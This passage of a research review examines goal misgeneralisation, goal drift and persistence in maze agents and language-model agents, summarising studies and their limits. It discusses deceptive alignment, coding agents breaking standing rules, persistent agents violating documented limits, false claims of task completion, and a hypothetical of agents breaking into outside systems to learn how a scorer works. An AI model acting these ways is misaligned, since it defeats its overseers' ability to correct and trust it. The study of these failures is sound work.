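Agents also still valued features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals had a feature in common, agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

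Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has an adjustable value. The value of an object is v = φ·Sw, where φ lists its features, w contains the adjustable values, and the matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how learning spills over to others. If training on a goal runs to completion, it changes the values by

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

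In other words, training adjusts the values until the goal is worth a fixed amount, 1/τ, and then stops.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all features are equally easy to learn, there is no spillover, and the fixed amount is 4. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| Stage | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
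| After training on red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 2 because the agent values crosses. Training adds only the missing 2, split between "black" and "cross", and does not reduce the value of "red". The agent reliably reaches black crosses when they are alone, so it looks fully trained, but given a choice it picks the red cross about 73% of the time. If it had trained on the two objects in the opposite order, it would prefer the black cross by the same margin.

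The full model uses 57 fitted numbers, shared by all the agents. Brown and Young tested it on 298 agents, including 190 that had a distracting second object in at least some of their training mazes. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives, including a version that considered only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less on average than in the example.

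The study used one network design, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent. Within those limits, it shows that an agent with no built-in intent module can have fairly coherent preferences, and that this coherence is not evidence that the preferences match the designer's.

### Telling the agent its goal

Adding a goal input with the word "coin" might not be enough to make the CoinRun agent pursue the coin. If every training attempt has the same goal, the input never changes and the network can do equally well by ignoring it.

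Training with several goals makes the network use its goal input, but it can still learn the wrong meaning for a goal. Suppose the corridor robot trains with "charger" and "door" as goals, and the charger is always on the right and the door on the left. It can learn that "charger" means right. If it does, and the owner swaps the two objects and asks for the charger, the robot will go to the door. Even with the wrong meaning, its goal would be readable, steer its actions and last, as a working intent representation requires.

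These experiments did not test this directly, but they show that having the relevant information in the input is not enough. Shah and colleagues' agent received its past rewards as an input and still followed the anti-expert. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained maze agents whose input always showed the cheese's location, and many still went to the corner where it usually lay. They also mention a 2023 study by Starace that explored whether plain-language task descriptions could steer agents towards the intended goal.

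The robot is less likely to misread a goal given as a position. "Square 5" means the same thing whatever is there, and hindsight relabelling lets the robot practise reaching every square it visits. But the owner has to know where the charger is. If the charger moves and the owner still enters 5, the robot will go to square 5 as instructed and run out of power.

A goal code can also leave out a distinction that never mattered in training. Suppose an agent learns to fetch red or yellow lines, and its goal code contains only the colour. The colour is enough to choose the right action in training, so Hyeon and colleagues' action-sufficiency gap is zero there. In a room with a yellow line and a yellow gem, the colour no longer identifies the goal. A gap of zero in training therefore does not guarantee that the code will be adequate elsewhere. If the designer also leaves the distinction out of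 the reward, the failure is partly due to a badly written reward, and more varied training alone will not fix it.

### Subgoals that cannot be reached

An agent that generates its own subgoals can also fail by choosing an impossible one. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study agents that use a learned model to propose states to aim for. They built a small game in which an agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and cannot drop either item.

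Some proposed targets can never occur, such as an image of the game with no agent in it. Others are possible states that the agent can no longer reach. For example, once it has both items, it cannot go back to having neither. This second problem is easy to overlook because the target looks normal and would have been reachable earlier.

Such targets mislead a planner because it calculates their value as if the robot will reach them. In the 21-square corridor, the charger is on square 21 and the gate between squares 8 and 9 is closed. The robot is on square 6 and considers square 11 as a subgoal. With γ = 0.9, square 11 has a value of 0.9⁹ = 0.387 when the gate is open. Discounting this by the five steps needed to get there gives 0.229, so the subgoal looks worthwhile. But the robot will end up on square 8, where it can't reach the charger while the gate stays closed.

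Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that estimates D, the number of steps the agent will need to reach a target. After each step from state s to state s′, it updates its estimate:

D(s, target) ← 1 + D(s′, target).

The estimate is 0 if the agent has arrived and infinite if the attempt has ended somewhere else. When the robot pushes against the gate, s and s′ are both square 8, so the estimate grows by 1 with each update. In practice, the evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps up to some maximum, so the agent can reject a target that it is very unlikely to reach in the time available. If the maximum is large enough, this removes the earlier ambiguity, where a very low value could mean either a distant goal or an impossible one.

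The evaluator also needs examples of impossible targets, which ordinary hindsight relabelling does not provide. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train it on targets proposed by the agent's own model and on states from other attempts. They report that the evaluator significantly reduced delusional behaviour and improved performance in several kinds of agent. A designer could use the evaluator's estimate to give the hierarchical agents the stopping rule they lacked, so that they drop a subgoal once it becomes impossible.

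*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats goal misgeneralisation as a form of delusional planning, but the two need different remedies. An evaluator that rejects unreachable targets would not reject the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, because it is easy to reach.

### Training on the largest shortfall

To correct a reachable but wrong goal, the training has to include situations where it leads to different behaviour from the intended one. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a training approach that can find such situations even if nobody knows the wrong goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed and tested whether it prevents goal misgeneralisation. The approach relies on *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a level θ and what the policy π achieves there:

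regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Standard training adjusts a policy to raise its average return. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training mazes have cheese in the corner and 10 have it elsewhere, and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1. A policy that always goes to the corner and stays there has an average return of 0.99. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop at this one. The policy would score 0 if every maze after training had the cheese elsewhere.

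*Minimax-regret* training is instead designed to minimize the largest regret. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in each of the 10 unusual mazes, so it fails badly by this measure even though such mazes are rare.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both claims. If the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the tolerance of standard training, some policy that training would accept pursues the wrong goal after deployment. Any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum comes within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels. This is because a policy that observes the whole level could act optimally in each one, so the optimum has zero regret and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε everywhere. The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot observe the whole level.

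Training on the levels with the lowest return would work less well than minimax-regret training. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy scores 0, and the agent learns nothing from practising on that maze. The maze's regret is also 0, so minimax-regret training does not select it.

The researchers tested these ideas in three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys tasks unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish task, 1% was enough.

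The two regret-based methods, both from earlier work, store high-regret levels and train the agent on them more often. In the corner task, every version taught the agent the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. The best version also edited stored levels to create similar ones and used a program to calculate the exact best return. It succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

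Few realistic tasks come with a program that can calculate the best possible return. The more practical version estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in each level, which can be far too low. If a maze has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero when it opens one again, although it could have opened two more. In the keys task, the level-editing method did worse than standard training when it relied on this estimate.

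The method also has to encounter the unusual levels. If training has none, a method that only replays old levels cannot find any. Level editing can create them, and this worked even when there were none to start with, but only with edits that could separate the two goals. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, where designers are probably most likely to have made a mistake.

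Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid needing rewards in new levels. Their algorithm examined unlabelled images from levels with moved coins and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at an example of each. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check, and the better agent missed the coin in over a quarter of levels. But the result shows one benefit of making goals explicit, since a person can compare them before the agent acts on either.

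### Better planning towards a wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues argue that improving an agent's planning can make a wrong goal more harmful. They consider an agent with one learned model that predicts the effects of its actions and another that scores the predicted outcomes. Poor predictions make the agent fail at whatever it attempts, so better ones help it succeed. But if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions help the agent achieve outcomes that the designer did not want.

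The reasoning is sound, but the harm depends on how much the two goals conflict. A corridor robot that wrongly seeks the right-hand end will never find a charger on the left if it plans well, but might reach it by accident if it plans badly. The agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than it would have by standing still. In CoinRun, however, the trained agent got slightly more coins than the random script, because avoiding hazards is useful for both goals.

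Ngo and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems that plan towards *internally represented goals*, meaning that the systems consistently choose actions by predicting whether these will lead to outcomes they favour. The researchers expect such goals to become more common, because planning makes good use of limited data. They also expect the goals to apply over longer periods and in more situations than the training covered. An agent with a wrong long-term goal and enough knowledge of its own training might behave well in order to earn high reward, so that training would leave its goal unchanged. In this case, known as *deceptive alignment*, goal persistence would make the agent's goal harder for the designer to correct.

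They describe this reasoning as pre-formal, and the experiments in mazes and games do not establish it. The Sokoban network contains plans, but nothing suggests that it has any knowledge of its own training. Brown and Young's agents kept their early goals simply because later training did little to remove them. This problem is milder, but it requires no planning or deception, so it could arise in quite simple agents.

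The argument therefore supports checking an agent's goal before improving its planning more than it supports avoiding explicit goals. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal even though it had no goal input. People can at least inspect an explicit goal and try to change it, as Mini and colleagues partly managed to do by editing the maze network's activations. However, the goal input of the robot that learned "charger" as "right" would look correct on inspection, and only a test with the charger on the left would reveal the mistake.

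## Tests and incidents involving language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next action, carries out that action and adds the result to the text the model receives. The designer usually states the goal in the *system prompt*, a block of instructions at the start of that text. The agent is therefore goal-conditioned: the goal is part of every input. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. In this reasoning, the model often restates its goal and writes a plan, which becomes part of the input for its later choices. Anyone can read these plans without a probe, but the plans may not determine the agent's actions.

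The goal an agent is given, the goal it states and the goal its actions serve can all differ. For example, suppose a fund's owner tells an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent might write that it is minimising emissions while it buys oil stocks because they are profitable. Its stated goal then matches its instructions, but its actions serve profit.

### Pressure in a trading simulation

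Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated fund of this kind to measure *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal over time. Each step is one quarter of trading. Some stocks suit a profit goal and others suit a low-emissions goal, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is pursuing.

In one setting, the agent receives emails and news articles in favor of the other goal over 30 quarters, but none contains an order to change. In another, the agent must first pursue the other goal as a temporary means, for example by making money until the fund reaches a certain size and then switching to cutting emissions. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on the right stocks, compared with a run without these complications, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. A second score measures whether the agent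 fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure produced drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only" goal and that it should ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case. The clearer wording may have strengthened the agent's pursuit of the goal, but it also specified whether the stakeholders' wishes should count.

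Returning to the original goal after a temporary one was harder, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases across 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

To find the cause, the researchers then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The random-string test is also hard to interpret, because an agent that copies random strings cannot trade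 at all, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal.

If copying is the explanation, an agent that repeats its first moves can appear committed to its goal while those moves remain correct, then appear to drift once the goal requires different ones. A test in which the right action never changes therefore can't distinguish commitment from copying.

Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goals at the end of some runs. Models that drifted more stated the wrong goal more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. In this experiment, the stated goal was a fairly good indicator of the goal the agent's actions served.

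### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave the models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the instructed goal.

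Some models identified the right goal without fully acting on it. After a long temporary phase, they invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Unclear instructions may partly explain this kind of failure. In the pressure test, GPT-5 mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. This clarification made little difference to most of the other models.

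In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, which showed strong goal persistence but went against their new instructions.

Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and administrators' messages pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift more easily than in the trading simulation. Moving a dying uninsured patient up the queue counts as drift, so a low score shows that the agent obeyed but is little evidence of whether it decided well.

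The direction of an agent's goal drift can reveal its own preferences. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing rule, such as to keep user records identifiable, and 12 requests in random order. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. They also tested the opposite rule, with the arguments reversed.

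GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke the rule to keep records identifiable until comments argued for privacy, then broke it nearly every time. It almost never broke the opposite rule, which favoured privacy. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy instead.

This asymmetry suggests that training gave each model fairly stable preferences, as Brown and Young found in their maze agents. An agent can therefore drift from its instructions *because* its preferences are consistent. The rise over time is harder to explain, since the agent encountered more persuasive comments with each request. Violations also rose in some runs without comments, but a second language model that checked for deliberate violations found none in those runs, so these violations may have been mistakes.

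### Lack of ability or lack of pursuit

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have collected a requested number of valid items. Two commercial coding agents completed many tasks that required 50 items, but when tasks required 100, they completed only three of nine attempts in each condition. The benchmark also records repeated work and false claims of completion, which are better evidence about persistence than the final result.

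An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, even if it never abandons its goal. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success roughly follows a geometric law, in which an agent that gets each step right with probability r completes n steps with probability rⁿ. Mittal projects a 24% success rate on 100-step tasks, which corresponds to about 98.6% reliability at each step.

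Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated ability from pursuit by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its skills. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the agent's average score, R_random is the score from random actions and R_able is the score it would get by fully using its abilities.

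In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. To find R_able, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and chose the two blocks with the highest estimates. Suppose towers built from random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated agent's towers average 18 cm and the real agent's average 17 cm. The real agent's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. An agent that is poor at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

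Most of the eight models tested did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when the goal was to build the tower than when it was to find the height. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then started building without acting on this sensible subgoal.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Urging one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but the model still fell far short of its estimated ability. A more direct test of persistence used a tower that fell down at a certain height, after which the agent could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models.

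The measure assumes that a model tries hard when given a single small task. If it takes too few measurements on that task as well, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score doesn't show that the model lacks goals because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with careful measuring. Arghal and colleagues likewise tested their grid agent's basic abilities before interpreting its failures. Its performance fell on harder grids, but not when they changed the grids without making them harder.

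### Systematic and random errors

An agent might fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They use a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the average outcome and the correct one, and variance is the spread of outcomes around their average. They call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*. Suppose a robot should stop on square 10, and its error is its squared distance from there.

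| Where the robot stops | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

Hägele and colleagues generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question or task. They used related formulas for multiple-choice questions, where the model gives probabilities for the answers, and for programming tasks, where the outcome is which tests the code passes.

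Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. On easy questions, larger models in the Qwen3 family had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

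Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more predictable. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 would have an error-incoherence of 0.4. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 would have an error-incoherence of 0.67, although its outcomes vary less.

The measure also differs from all three senses of coherence used here. If the robot that stops on 7 or 13 chose one at the start of each attempt and went straight there, it would be dynamically consistent and persistent within each attempt, but it would still have the highest possible error-incoherence. A model that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may guess differently each time while always trying to answer correctly. A model with a false belief may give the same wrong answer every time without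 having a wrong goal.

It is also unclear whether long reasoning causes the variance, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where its uncertainty is already high. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit, error-incoherence fell slightly in all the models except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning can help, even though unusually long attempts are a sign of higher variance.

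The prediction about future failures is the weakest part of the argument. Most of the tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives did not meaningfully conflict with those answers. A consistently wrong goal is unlikely to appear under these conditions. The researchers acknowledge that systematic error could dominate if the training objective were badly specified.

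### Writing a goal down and reading it again

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of written plans. The researchers studied SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. Its standard instructions contain a four-part plan: read the code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. They removed the plan, altered it, or repeated it every five steps, and analysed 21,120 attempts by four models.

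The overall score is the cube root of the product of three measures: the share of the plan's parts that the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and whether it did anything outside the plan. An agent that reads the code, changes it and stops has done two of the plan's four parts, so the first two measures are both 0.5. It has done nothing outside the plan, so the third is 1 and the overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

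All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Two of them, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, did only slightly worse because they still followed much of the same procedure. The models generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. This result overstates the harm for DeepSeek-R1, because it produced malformed commands in hundreds of attempts when its plan changed.

Reminding an agent of its plan tests persistence more cleanly than removing the plan, because repeating the plan gives the agent no new information. Reminders improved success for all four models, and Liu and colleagues report that the reminders stopped agents from exploring irrelevant parts of the code. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely with reminders, so they must have helped the other three models in some way that the compliance score doesn't measure.

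Following the plan more closely does not always help. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, which may be sensible. The agent fixed some bugs only without the plan, in part because the instruction to reproduce the bug had led it to write a faulty test and then keep changing its code to pass that test.

An agent can also store intentions outside the main text and retrieve them later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a list of things it intends to do at the right time. Deleting unfinished intentions whenever a new event arrived lowered its score for timely actions by about two points. When the assistant kept one-off intentions after acting on them, it gave more unnecessary help. It therefore benefited from keeping an intention until it was fulfilled and then dropping it, as in Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention.

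*Use and Disuse* (2026) reports a larger effect, but on weaker evidence. When several tasks were interleaved, the agent scored 88.7% with its explicit intent included in the instructions for what to remember and 65.6% without it. Each condition was run only once, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that removing an agent's store of commitments raised its rate of abandoning the plan from 0 to 100%. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the agent without the store was never shown the plan. The program worked out which plan the complete system would have adopted and scored the agent on whether it followed that plan, so a failure to follow it can hardly be called abandonment. The result was also defined in only two of three runs, and no agent in the project completed a level of its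 game.

Giving an agent more reminders does not always help. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that choosing when to remind an agent and what to remind it of improved average success by 2.8 points over showing it everything in its memory at every step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that a simpler memory system did not improve performance on long tasks for any of ten models and made it worse for six.

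Most of these studies measured success, and none repeatedly offered an agent the same choice to see whether a written goal made its choices more consistent. Researchers could test this in the trading simulation by giving the agent identical prices and messages at several points, with and without a reminder of its goal.

### Persistence beyond the task's limits

Language models vary widely in how long they keep pursuing a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave several models a net-filling task like the one Holton and colleagues used with people. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias towards persistence similar to people's, while the other models' persistence ranged from one extreme to the other.

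Greater persistence can conflict with what a designer wants. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents long tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Across four models, making the agents more persistent raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. The more persistent agents were better at pursuing the task, but they more often broke limits that the designer also wanted them to respect.

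Similar questions would arise if agents overstepped their limits outside a controlled experiment. For example, a group of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation might break into the systems of a company outside the evaluation. If they did so to learn how the evaluation's scorer works, which is one possible motive, their actions would be aimed more at the score than at the assigned task.

However, the break-in alone wouldn't be enough to identify their goal. An agent may exceed its authority because it is too persistent, has drifted to another goal, or has misunderstood the limits.

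Written reasoning can help distinguish these explanations, but it may not reflect the process that chose the action. Arike and colleagues scored their agents on trades for this reason. Incidents also lack a comparison group. If only some of the agents joined the break-in, the rest couldn't serve as one, because they had the same instructions and may have been in contact with the others.

A better comparison would draw on Ward and colleagues' test of intention. Investigators could repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation and tell some groups of agents in advance exactly how the scorer works. If those groups no longer attacked outside targets while the others still did, that would be good evidence that the agents had attacked to find out how the scorer works.
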